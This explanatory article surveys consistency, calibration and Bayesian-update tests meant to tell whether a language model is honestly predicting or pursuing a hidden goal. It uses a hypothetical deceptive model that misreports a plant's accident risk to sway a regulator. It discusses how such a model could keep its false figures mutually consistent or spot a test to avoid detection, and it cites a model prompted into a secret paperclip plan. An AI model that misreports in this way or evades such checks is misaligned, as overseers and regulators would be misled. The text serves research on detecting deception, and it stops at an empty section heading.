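# Consistency and calibration tests of whether an AI model is really predicting

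## What it means for a model to be predicting rather than pursuing a goal

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new examples. Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this with text. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. After enough adjustments, the model can continue almost any text. Software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

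A model's output depends on the text it starts from. Conditioning a model means choosing that text, or some other observation, and treating the output as a prediction of what would go with it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this to get useful work safely out of very capable models, for instance by having them predict what human researchers would write after long work on a problem. A model would not need aims of its own to make such predictions.

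The proposal fails if the model has aims. Here, a predictor is a model that outputs its best estimate of what someone would observe under the stated condition, regardless of the output's effects. A goal-directed model chooses at least some of its stated predictions for the outcomes they would cause. Both produce sentences and numbers of the same form, so a user who sees only the answers has to work out which kind of model wrote them.

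### Conditional probability and the plant example

Suppose a regulator may approve an industrial plant (call this event A), and a serious accident may follow (X). The conditional probability of X given A, written P(X|A), is the share of the cases with A in which X happens too:

P(X|A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Suppose the honest values are P(A) = 0.6 for approval, P(X|A) = 0.10 for an accident given approval, and P(X|not A) = 0.02 for an accident given refusal. An accident is still possible after a refusal because old equipment would stay in use. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the regulator approves in 600, and 60 of those contain an accident. It refuses in the other 400, and 8 of those contain one. That makes 68 accidents, so P(X) = 0.068. The direction of the condition matters because P(X|A) is 10%, while P(A|X) is 60/68, or about 88%.

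The risk of an accident at a plant "given" regulatory approval can mean more than one thing. If someone observes that the regulator has approved the plant, the approval is evidence about the plant, since regulators tend to approve plants with good safety files. If someone instead causes the approval, for example by forcing it through regardless of the file, it doesn't provide that evidence. The risk of an accident can differ between the two cases. A prompt that only asks the model to suppose an approval doesn't specify which case the user means.

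Prompting a language model comes closest to observing. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as inferring backward from an observation to the states of the world that would probably have produced it. For example, if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely there yesterday. When a reader of the online version doubted that models work this way internally, one of them replied that they meant it only as a way to think about models. In practice, a user can condition only on things that could appear in the model's data, such as a news report that the regulator approved the plant, which could be false.

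### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best mark by reporting its real probability. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an accident and 0 for none, and lower is better. Take a forecaster whose real probability of an accident after approval is 0.10. Reporting 0.10, it expects a score of

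0.10 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.0900.

Now let a goal-directed model aim at getting the plant approved. It reports P(X|A) = 0.03, to make approval look safe, and expects

0.10 × (1 − 0.03)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.03)² = 0.0949.

Under this rule, any misreport raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the truth. This one is off by 0.07, so it adds 0.0049, and smaller lies add even less. The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under it, the same misreport raises the expected penalty from 0.325 to 0.378. Pre-training uses this rule, under the name cross-entropy loss, with the next token as the event.

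The guarantee holds only if the report does not affect the event. An accident forecast violates this condition if a regulator reads it before deciding, because the decision can change the chance of an accident. Rubi and Johannes make the general point in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a system that only answers questions can still manipulate the world through its answers. Some researchers have looked for training schemes that leave a predictor indifferent to such consequences.

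### Getting a probability out of a language model

Researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, ask the model to state a probability, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. These methods often give different results.

Token probabilities are easiest to read when the answer is a single token. The researcher asks a yes-or-no question, runs the model once and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Numbers take more calculation, which *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) sets out. If a model splits 23 into two tokens, the probability of 23 is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". The probability of the answer 2 includes only cases where the model would stop after "2", since the others belong to longer numbers such as 20. The experimenters could see only the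 five most likely tokens. They added up the probabilities of the valid answers among those five and treated the case as unreliable if the total was below 0.90. Longer answers can require many more runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airport codes would take between 300 and 900 runs of the model.

Asking a model to state a probability is easy and works with any model. But the model generates its answer as text, and the stated probability may not match its token probabilities.

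Counting answers over repeated samples can fail badly, even though it looks like the most natural method. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports that a model asked 300 times to name one destination gave only two different places, while a single request for a whole distribution returned 35. Small samples are also noisy. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant in which the model writes out 30 draws in a row. With 30 independent draws and a true probability of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.055, so the count could not reliably distinguish the honest 0.10 for the plant from the false 0.03. The same paper warns that token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few answers much more sharply than human opinion does.

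*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of method matters. Kim and Kang recorded five open models' answers to four sets of factual questions, along with the confidence each model stated. They then measured the token probability of the same answers after different preceding texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure.

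Kim and Kang then compared the calibration of stated and token confidence, meaning how closely each matches the share of answers that are right. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which method was better calibrated depended on the preceding text. This may be why earlier studies contradicted one another, some favouring stated numbers, some token probabilities and some agreement among samples. The five main models were small and the questions had known answers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to forecasts by the largest systems. Four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. A tester who compares P(X|A) from one method with P(X) from another may therefore find a gap that is not caused by a goal.

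### Rival accounts of what the model is doing

Models with quite different internal mechanisms could perform well in pre-training. Hubinger and colleagues list nine candidates and discard four: a loose collection of heuristics, a model of token transitions, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, and an agent pursuing a proxy goal such as grammatical correctness. They doubt that any of these four could predict well enough once models reach human-level ability. They describe the other five by what each one tracks in the world, which they call its "camera", and by how it turns its prediction of what the camera will show into an output.

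| Structure | What it tracks | How it picks an output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model of the world | A fixed physical source of data, such as what certain websites showed from 2015 to 2022 | Gives what that source would most likely show next |
| General inductor | Every process that might have generated its data | Weighs the predictions of all of them by how well each fits so far |
| Agent minimising its loss | What the training set contains, assuming that it is in training | Takes the output with the lowest loss |
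| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | The prompts it will get over a long period, and their correct continuations | Takes the policy with the best total accuracy, at the price of some bad predictions |
| Deceptive agent | Whatever it wants more of, such as paperclips | Takes the output that leads to the most of it |

All five of these can give the same answer during training. The training text already exists, so no output can change what comes next in it. The loss-minimising agent therefore does best by predicting the text well, and the same is ordinarily true of the agent that cares about long-run accuracy. The deceptive agent predicts well because training would otherwise alter it, and it could no longer pursue its goal later. For example, all five would aim for the true continuation if they were asked in training to continue an old report on a plant.

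A predictive model of the world and an agent pursuing long-run accuracy can give different answers when someone will act on them. The predictive model gives 0.10 for the accident. The agent might change the figure to steer the regulator toward a decision that would make later questions easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues require the model they want to be myopic, which rules this out. A myopic model makes each output the best prediction available and does not trade one prediction against another. A deceptive agent that benefits from the plant gives 0.03.

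Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a predictor than a deceptive agent. Their argument depends on how much a model must store to have a given goal. Any capable model needs a detailed picture of the world. To pursue a goal like satisfying human preferences, it must also store where in that picture the preferences lie and what they amount to, which is complicated. A deceptive agent can skip this by keeping some simple goal of its own and working out what its trainers want when it needs to. A complicated goal also makes deception more likely if the model learns rough substitutes for that goal first, because the model is then more likely to understand its training before it has fully learned the intended goal. Deception has hardly any such advantage when the intended goal is prediction, because once a model has its picture of the world, an instruction to minimise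 prediction error takes almost no further space.

In support, they add that pre-training rewards only the next prediction, whereas deception benefits only a model that cares about later outcomes. They also argue that a model must understand its own situation to deceive its trainers, and that this understanding helps little in predicting ordinary text. A reader, Jacob Pfau, objected that this second advantage of pre-training may shrink as developers filter their data more carefully. Hubinger answered that such understanding does matter in pre-training, but less than it does for a model that acts directly in the world.

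Hubinger and his coauthors acknowledge a weak spot in the argument. A predictor also has to know how the world turns into data, including in circumstances that its training never covered, and that knowledge takes space too. Seeking power and inferring the rest as needed might be more compact. The comparison therefore depends on which camera is simpler to specify, which they have not measured. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) gives Hubinger's later judgment that the argument had held up well. He lowered his probability of catastrophic misalignment from pre-training alone to 1–5%, from 5–10% at the start of 2024, citing the fact that models have stayed predictors through a great deal of scaling. That is decent evidence against a clumsy agent but much weaker evidence against a deceptive one, which would also look like a predictor.

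The estimate also leaves out everything after pre-training. Developers then train assistants on human ratings and on tasks. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, conditioned in a complicated way. It could also be an agent that seeks high ratings. In the later essay, Hubinger worries more about training that rewards success at long real-world tasks.

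### A model with a goal and a model of someone with a goal

A language model has to keep track of what people want in order to write about them well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a pre-trained model continuing a story in which a former colleague wants David's recommendation for a job that David secretly wants himself. The model has David write a lukewarm recommendation. This continuation depends on David's desire for the job, but we don't need to suppose that the model wants the job too.

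The same caution applies when the character is an AI. Marks and colleagues report that when someone started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. They doubt that any training after the first stage would have rewarded that goal. Paperclips are the stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so a model predicting what an AI with a secret would say could easily mention them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model also has aims apart from the character's. On one view, it runs the character neutrally, as an operating system runs a program. On the opposite view, it has its own aims and uses the assistant character as a mask.

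*Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes predicting from pursuing a goal in a way that could be tested. A model can still be predicting when it produces text that shows goal-seeking, and any useful model will produce plenty of such text. If the model itself were pursuing a goal, its probabilities would have to be biased somewhere, because an ideal predictor makes no systematic errors. The essay excludes cases where giving any one of several answers would make that answer come true, since a model could then choose among them without losing accuracy.

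A biased estimate doesn't by itself show that a model isn't predicting, because the model may be accurately predicting a biased source. If a model is asked to continue a lobbyist's brief for the plant, 0.03 may be an excellent prediction of the figure in the brief. Even a neutral-looking question can have this problem if it resembles documents written mostly by people who play down accidents. For a related set of tests, Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing the model with humans, since a model that behaves much more like an agent than people do is probably not just predicting a person, though it could be predicting something more agent-like than a person. For the plant, the prompt has to specify whose estimate the model should give, and the tester needs some idea of how biased an accurate imitation of that source would be.

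### What a test result is worth

How much any test can show depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is a predictor divided by its probability if the model is goal-directed. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is a predictor by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

odds after = odds before × P(result | predictor) / P(result | goal-directed)

Suppose a predictor would pass a test 95% of the time, failing occasionally because of noise, and a goal-directed model would pass it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so someone who began at even odds should now be about 83% confident that the model is a predictor. If the predictor's pass rate stays at 95% but the goal-directed model would pass 90% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.06 and a pass raises confidence from 50% to 51%.

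Low loss in pre-training is close to the second case, since every structure in the table can achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues say their proposed questions for detecting agent-like behaviour have a similar limit, because a deceptive model could give whatever answers avoid detection. The questions may reveal early signs of deception but cannot rule it out. They are also wary of spot-checks against known facts, partly because a model might guess when a check is coming. The ratio's denominator also depends on which goal-directed model the tester has in mind. A careless model that alters a single number will pass at a very different rate from a careful one that adjusts all its related answers, so the tester has to specify how skilled the model is and how much it would risk for its goal.

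Waiting to see whether an accident happens has the same difficulty. Suppose the regulator believes the model's false figure of 0.03, when the honest figure is 0.10, and approves the plant. The probability of no accident is 0.97 under the false figure and 0.90 under the honest one, so if no accident follows, the evidence favours the false figure by 1.08 to 1. An accident would favour the honest figure by 3.3 to 1, but if the true risk is 0.10, one follows only one in ten approvals. In the other nine, the record of a single plant slightly favours the model that misreported the risk.

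## Do a model's conditional probabilities obey the laws of probability?

A tester can check a model's answers against one another before the regulator has decided about the plant. The laws of probability link the risk of an accident after approval to the overall risk of an accident. If a model lowers the risk after approval to make approval look safe, it must adjust other figures to match or leave a contradiction. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys these laws. A coherent set can still be wrong, as when someone gives heads and tails 50% each for a loaded coin.

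### Four rules applied to the plant

Most coherence tests use some version of four rules. The honest figures for the plant satisfy all of them. The last column shows the effect of replacing only the model's honest 0.10 for an accident after approval with the false 0.03.

| Rule | What it requires | Honest figures | With the false 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.068 + 0.932 = 1 | No change |
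| Conjunction bounds | P(A and X) is no more than P(A) or P(X), and no less than P(A) + P(X) − 1 or zero | 0.060 is below both 0.6 and 0.068 | No change |
| Product rule | P(A) × P(X given A) = P(A and X) | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 | 0.018 against 0.060 |
| Total probability | P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A) | 0.060 + 0.008 = 0.068 | 0.026 against 0.068 |

The false figure passes the first two rules because neither involves a conditional probability. It breaks the other two.

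The residual is the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer that its other answers imply. Here the direct answer is 0.068 and the implied one is 0.026, a difference of only 4.2 percentage points. For a rare event, log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a better measure of how much that difference matters. The log-odds are −2.62 and −3.62, so the residual is about 1.0. This means the direct answer gives an accident 2.7 times the odds that the model's other answers imply.

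The residual doesn't show which answer is false. The same inconsistency would appear if the accident risk after approval really were 0.03 and the model had exaggerated the overall risk.

The last two rules also hold only when "given approval" means that someone observes an approval. For an approval that a minister forces through, an honest estimate of the risk might be 0.15. With 0.15, the total-probability rule gives 0.098 instead of 0.068, but the tester caused this mismatch by asking about the wrong kind of condition.

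### The Dutch book argument

The best-known reason for obeying these rules is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The argument assumes that people treat their probabilities as fair prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that someone who gives an event probability q should be willing to pay up to q for a contract worth 1 if the event happens, and to sell that contract for q or more. In the paper's example, exactly one of two events must happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent pays 1.10 for the two contracts and gets back 1 whichever event happens.

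The false plant figures lose money too. Suppose the model gives approval 0.6, an accident given approval 0.03, and approval followed by an accident 0.06. A trader can make three deals with it:

- The trader sells the model, for $6, a contract that pays $100 if the regulator approves the plant and an accident follows.
- The trader buys from the model, for $3, a contract that pays $100 if there is an accident, with a refund if the regulator refuses.
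- The trader buys from the model, for $1.80, a contract that pays $3 if the regulator approves.

The trader begins with $1.20 in hand. After an approval, the two $100 contracts cancel out whether or not there is an accident, and the third pays $3. After a refusal, the trader gets the $3 refund. The trader gains $4.20 in every case, which is $100 times the difference between 0.060 and 0.018.

A Dutch book exists exactly when a set of probabilities breaks one of the axioms, so finding one proves that the probabilities can't all come from a single distribution. This holds even though a language model that outputs a probability of 0.03 hasn't agreed to trade at that price and has no money to lose. Even a person might refuse to both buy and sell at their own probability, because they dislike risk or suspect that the other side knows more. These objections weaken the argument only as advice about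 betting.

The proof holds however small the error is. Answers of 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its negation guarantee a loss, as 0.50 and 0.90 do, and a trader can make the loss any size by raising the stakes. A trader also can't use a Dutch book to expose false probabilities that are consistent with each other. If the model also lowers the joint probability to 0.018 and the overall risk to 0.026, the trader has no sure profit, but the regulator still gets a false figure.

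### Coherent text and incoherent answers

Autoregressive models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, write one token after another. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The model's distribution over texts therefore obeys the product rule by construction, however the model was trained.

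This implies very little about the plant. Suppose a tester asks in one conversation whether the plant will have a serious accident, and in another whether it will have one if the regulator approves. The model has a probability of answering "yes" after each prompt. Because the prompts are different strings, the laws of probability for strings allow any pair of values. The answers conflict only when we consider what the sentences mean and see that they concern the same accident. Coherence tests therefore compare answers to different prompts about the same propositions.

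In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein uses the term semantic coherence for token probabilities that respect meaning. For instance, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?" He argues that even a model with this property would give incoherent answers. In one of his examples, the probability of "yes" is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", which makes sense if A and B can't both be true. But a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B".

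Goldstein thinks that stated probabilities have a similar problem. When a model writes "0.03", it outputs the probability claim most likely to follow the prompt, which is different from judging how likely an accident is. He concludes that the forecasts of any language model must be incoherent. But he assumes that the model is uncertain which probability claim is right. That seems reasonable for next year's elections, but much less so for a problem where the prompt gives every number and the model only has to calculate. We have to measure how incoherent models are in practice.

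Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *ConTestS*, looked for incoherence in a model's probabilities for single words. They hid two neighbouring tokens in a text and calculated the model's probability for the original pair in two ways. One multiplies the probability of the first token, with both hidden, by the probability of the second token once the first is visible. The other starts with the second token. The two results should be equal if the model's probabilities come from a single joint distribution.

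Training doesn't force a model's conditional probabilities to fit one distribution, though. For example, a model might put the accident risk at 0.10 after approval and 0.02 after refusal, but assign approval a probability of 0.6 whether or not an accident follows. Each figure is a valid probability on its own, but they can't all be right, because if accidents are more common after approval, an accident is evidence that the regulator approved.

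Wagner and his coauthors ran the test on masked language models such as RoBERTa, which learn by filling gaps in text, and on autoregressive models such as Llama 2, which they prompted to fill the gap. Some of the texts were news articles published after the models were trained. Every model failed the test. The autoregressive models had larger discrepancies than the masked models, and these grew with model size, while larger masked models were more consistent than smaller ones.

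This doesn't contradict the guarantee for text that a model generates from left to right. An autoregressive model needs an instruction to fill a gap, so the two orders involve different prompts. The result does suggest that the answers didn't come from a single distribution over the sentence. The test was also fairly lenient, since Wagner and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent only if its discrepancies tended to fall on one side of zero. The models are several generations old, and filling in a hidden word is very different from forecasting an accident.

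### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A Dutch book gives only a yes or no. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned it into a measure by limiting how much the trader can win. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker, a dealer who always offers a price but moves it as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, it is

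V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

If q is exactly 1 − p, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 are like giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency, and they produce a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and his coauthors chose this as their threshold, so any set of answers that scores 0.01 or more fails.

The metric penalizes the same error more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.10, but they score 0.057, more than five times as much. That seems right, since giving an event a 1% chance is a far stronger claim than giving it a 60% chance.

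For the product rule, the metric compares u, the product P(A) × P(X|A), with v, the direct answer for P(A and X):

V = −2 log( √(uv) + √((1 − u)(1 − v)) ).

With the false plant figure, u is 0.018 and v is 0.060, so V is about 0.013 and the model narrowly fails. If the model's output to the regulator had been 0.05 instead of 0.03, V would be about 0.005 and the model would pass, even though 0.05 is only half the real risk.

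Paleka and his coauthors also use a frequentist metric, based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. The forecaster reports these frequencies honestly, but they contain some random error because it runs a limited number of simulations. The metric measures a contradiction relative to this random error. With 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level, a pair like 0.5 and 0.59 just passes, and the plant figures fail again. The choice of 400 sets how much inconsistency to tolerate. Paleka and his coauthors did not measure how much any real model's answers vary.

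### Coherence and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and his coauthors then asked whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

GPT-4o combined these into sets of logically related questions, such as whether the United States will pass a certain law, whether Canada will adopt a certain policy, and whether both will happen. Another step removed unnatural combinations, like the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice production. A further model call rejected sets with faulty logic, though any it missed would make the forecaster look incoherent.

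The forecasters were models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, some prompted to reason first. Most answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten rules, with every question in a separate call. The researchers compared each forecaster's average arbitrage score with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

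| Compared with the Brier score | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The product rule did best, plausibly because a forecaster needs some idea of how events relate to one another to pass it. Paleka and his coauthors point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, rewording and total probability checks but fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

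The correlations partly reflect general ability, since a better model is likely to be both more coherent and more accurate. A model's errors on MMLU predict its Brier score almost as well as the ten rules do together. The product rule does better, but it is the best of ten rules compared on at most 14 forecasters, some of which are the same model with a different prompt. With so few forecasters, the correlation of −0.36 for negation could easily be due to chance. The correlations also depend on the metric. On the forecasting-site questions, the correlation for total probability rises from 0.20 to 0.77 under the frequentist metric.

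None of the models came close to perfect coherence. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the product-rule checks on the forecasting-site questions. On the news questions, it failed 52% and 66%, respectively. If the plant's regulator had asked o1-mini for probabilities, they could easily have contradicted each other.

The experiment can't establish that o1-mini had no single set of beliefs about these events, because a model with settled beliefs would also fail if it turned them into numbers noisily. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same questions repeatedly.

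### Incoherence that survives rewording

In *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint from October, Potash (2026) did ask repeated questions, and tested much newer models. The paper starts from Scientist AI, a proposal by the research organisation LawZero for a model that only predicts. Such a model could answer a question directly, or it could consider several explanations of the evidence and average its predictions under each. By the law of total probability, the two answers should agree. Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models' answers already agree in this way.

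In his test, the model must infer a hidden cause from records in the prompt. One problem asks whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have made conflicting reports. Each is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt gives each source's track record.

The model gives four probabilities in separate calls: that the plant will close, that one of the sources (the Vigoum Gazette) is careful, that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and that it will close if the Gazette is careless. The correct answers, in that order, are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. They satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

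Other problems concern faulty machines, or claims with several parts that different sources confirm or deny. Some prompts give all the numbers, while others give only phrases such as "almost always correct". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings to separate three parts of the residual. Suppose a problem has residuals of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 under the three wordings. These average zero, so the model is unstable but doesn't consistently contradict itself on that problem, and the variation is wording noise. If the residual is +0.3 under all three wordings, the contradiction persists.

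Persistent residuals can then differ from problem to problem, some positive and some negative, which Potash calls spread. They can also share an average lean, which he calls direction. A positive direction means that direct answers tend to be higher than the model's other answers imply. After a correction for the noise that remains in an average of three wordings, the parts combine as

persistent residual² = spread² + direction².

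| Model | Mean residual | Wording noise | Persistent residual | Spread | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
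| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.32 | +0.14 |

All figures are in log-odds. The mean residual averages absolute values over 90 problems, while the other columns come from the smaller set with repeated wordings. DeepSeek's persistent residual can exceed its mean because the two cover different sets of problems, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most problems but badly off on a few.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were very coherent, with average gaps of less than two percentage points. Repeating the question in different wordings reveals a difference between GLM and Gemini, which have the same mean residual. Averaging the answers over wordings removes most of GLM's contradictions but leaves most of Gemini's. Potash found persistent incoherence in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimates rest on only 83 comparisons, so the ranges are wide. Opus's estimate of 0.00, for example,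 is compatible with values up to 0.14.

Most of the persistent incoherence is spread. The leans are small and point different ways in different models, so they don't appear to be a bias that all language models share. A residual of 1.0, like the one for the plant, would be far above any model's average, but residuals on single problems vary much more than the averages do. Haiku had a residual above 0.5 in 32 of 130 comparisons, and GPT in only 2. A tester would need to know a model's usual residuals before reading much into one large contradiction.

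Models were much less coherent on harder questions. When the prompt supplied every number for a simple calculation, no model had a mean residual above 0.055. On claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, Gemini reached 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. This fits the doubt about Goldstein's guarantee. Models can be almost perfectly coherent when they only have to calculate the answer, but they become less coherent when they have to supply the numbers themselves. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another did, its answers were no more coherent.

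Every problem has a known correct probability, so Potash could also compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, larger residuals tended to occur with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some correlation is inevitable, because if two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

When Gemini's answers were badly inconsistent, its direct answer was usually the worse one, but for Haiku and DeepSeek, the answer assembled from the parts was usually worse. So if one of these models gave 0.068 directly for the plant and its answers for the parts implied 0.026, the regulator would have no general rule for choosing between the two numbers.

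Potash also included problems about cause and effect, one of which involved 500 batteries. Technicians chose slow charging mostly for batteries from a newer, better production line. Of the batteries they charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. If they charged batteries slowly regardless of production line, the figure would be 52.6%.

The models nearly always distinguished these two questions. On one problem of this type, DeepSeek and GLM each gave the observed rate when the question was about causing the charge. All their other answers were correct, so this error produced a residual of 0.30 for DeepSeek and 0.46 for GLM. A tester could not tell from those residuals that the models had misread the question rather than made a biased forecast.

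The two most coherent models answered as if from a single set of beliefs, even though each call excluded the answers from the others. But every call contained the same records, so a model that worked out each answer from scratch would be just as consistent if it calculated well. When a model makes a forecast about a real plant, the prompt has no such table, and the model must rely on what it learned in training.

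### Separate conversations and single ones

In work also from 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested forecasts of that kind. They took questions about future events from the ForecastBench collection and wrote logically related versions. They checked three rules with ten scenarios each: the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and a harder target can't be more probable than an easier one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 answered each question twice, once in a separate conversation and once in a conversation that contained the earlier questions and answers.

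For almost every combination of model and rule, the model's answers in separate conversations broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance of closing below $140, although any price below $140 is also below $150.

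Within one conversation, the violations became much rarer. Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in only one of the 30.

The high figure needs caution because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small, on the grounds that a trader can exploit a gap of any size. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model could fail just by giving slightly different numbers on two occasions. In the scenarios with targets, the model had to put six probabilities in the right order, and a single error meant failure. Potash's separation of wording noise from persistent incoherence would help here. The clashes over Taiwan and Nvidia are much too large to be rounding errors, but without repeated answers we can't tell how many of the failures would persist.

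Filbry and her or his coauthors conclude that the models know the rules but carry no shared representation from one conversation to the next.

The drop within a single conversation supports the first half of that, but it is weaker evidence about belief. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% for a blockade can get a coherent answer for no blockade by subtracting from 100, even if it picked the 35% at random.

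These results fit Goldstein's distinction between the agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs in every conversation, and the agent of the context, which would exist for only one conversation. His argument counts mainly against the agent of the model. If he is right, a tester who asks the plant questions in separate conversations may be comparing several short-lived forecasters, whose figures could conflict even if none of them had a goal. Asking all the questions in one conversation avoids this problem, but the model's false 0.03 is then in its context, so it can give a consistent overall risk of 0.026.

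## Do predictions change correctly when evidence is added?

After collecting a model's answers about the plant, a tester can add evidence, such as a failed safety inspection, and ask again. Bayes' rule determines how much the estimated accident risk should rise, given how often inspectors fail dangerous plants and safe ones. A model that gives false figures to serve a goal would have to keep them consistent as each new fact is added, including facts it didn't foresee.

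### Supposing, learning and intervening

An honest model can give different answers to questions that look alike, so the tester first has to know which answers ought to agree.

| What the tester does | Example | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to suppose an approval | "If the regulator approves the plant, how likely is an accident?" | 0.10 |
| Tells the model about an approval | "The regulator approved the plant yesterday. How likely is an accident?" | 0.25, in the case below |
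| Asks about causing an approval | "If a minister forces the approval through, how likely is an accident?" | 0.15 |

The third answer differs from the first because a forced approval gives no evidence about the plant's safety file. The second can differ from the first because the model learns both that the regulator approved the plant and that someone has sent this message. Residents who have noticed leaks may be more likely to ask. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 approved plants will have an accident, and that someone asks about 30% of those and 10% of the others. That makes 30 questions about plants that will have an accident and 90 about plants that won't, so an accident follows in 30 of 120 cases, or 25%.

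The tester's first question also has a sender, but if the tester asks it about every plant on a list, being asked gives the model no new information. The message might also be false. If a model gives it a 90% chance of being true, expects a refusal otherwise, and ignores what the asking implies, it should answer 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092. Some things can be supposed but never learned from a message. For example, anyone can suppose that the plant has a leak nobody will ever discover, but a report of such a leak would mean somebody had discovered it.

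A test prompt can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that the better models become at updating, the harder it is to evaluate them without their taking the evaluation into account. A model that infers from suspiciously neat numbers that the plant is fictional may solve a puzzle instead of making a forecast. A partial remedy is to ask the model what probability it would give if an unknown user sent it a certain message, quoted in full, and then to send exactly that message in a new conversation.

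### Why the expected change is zero

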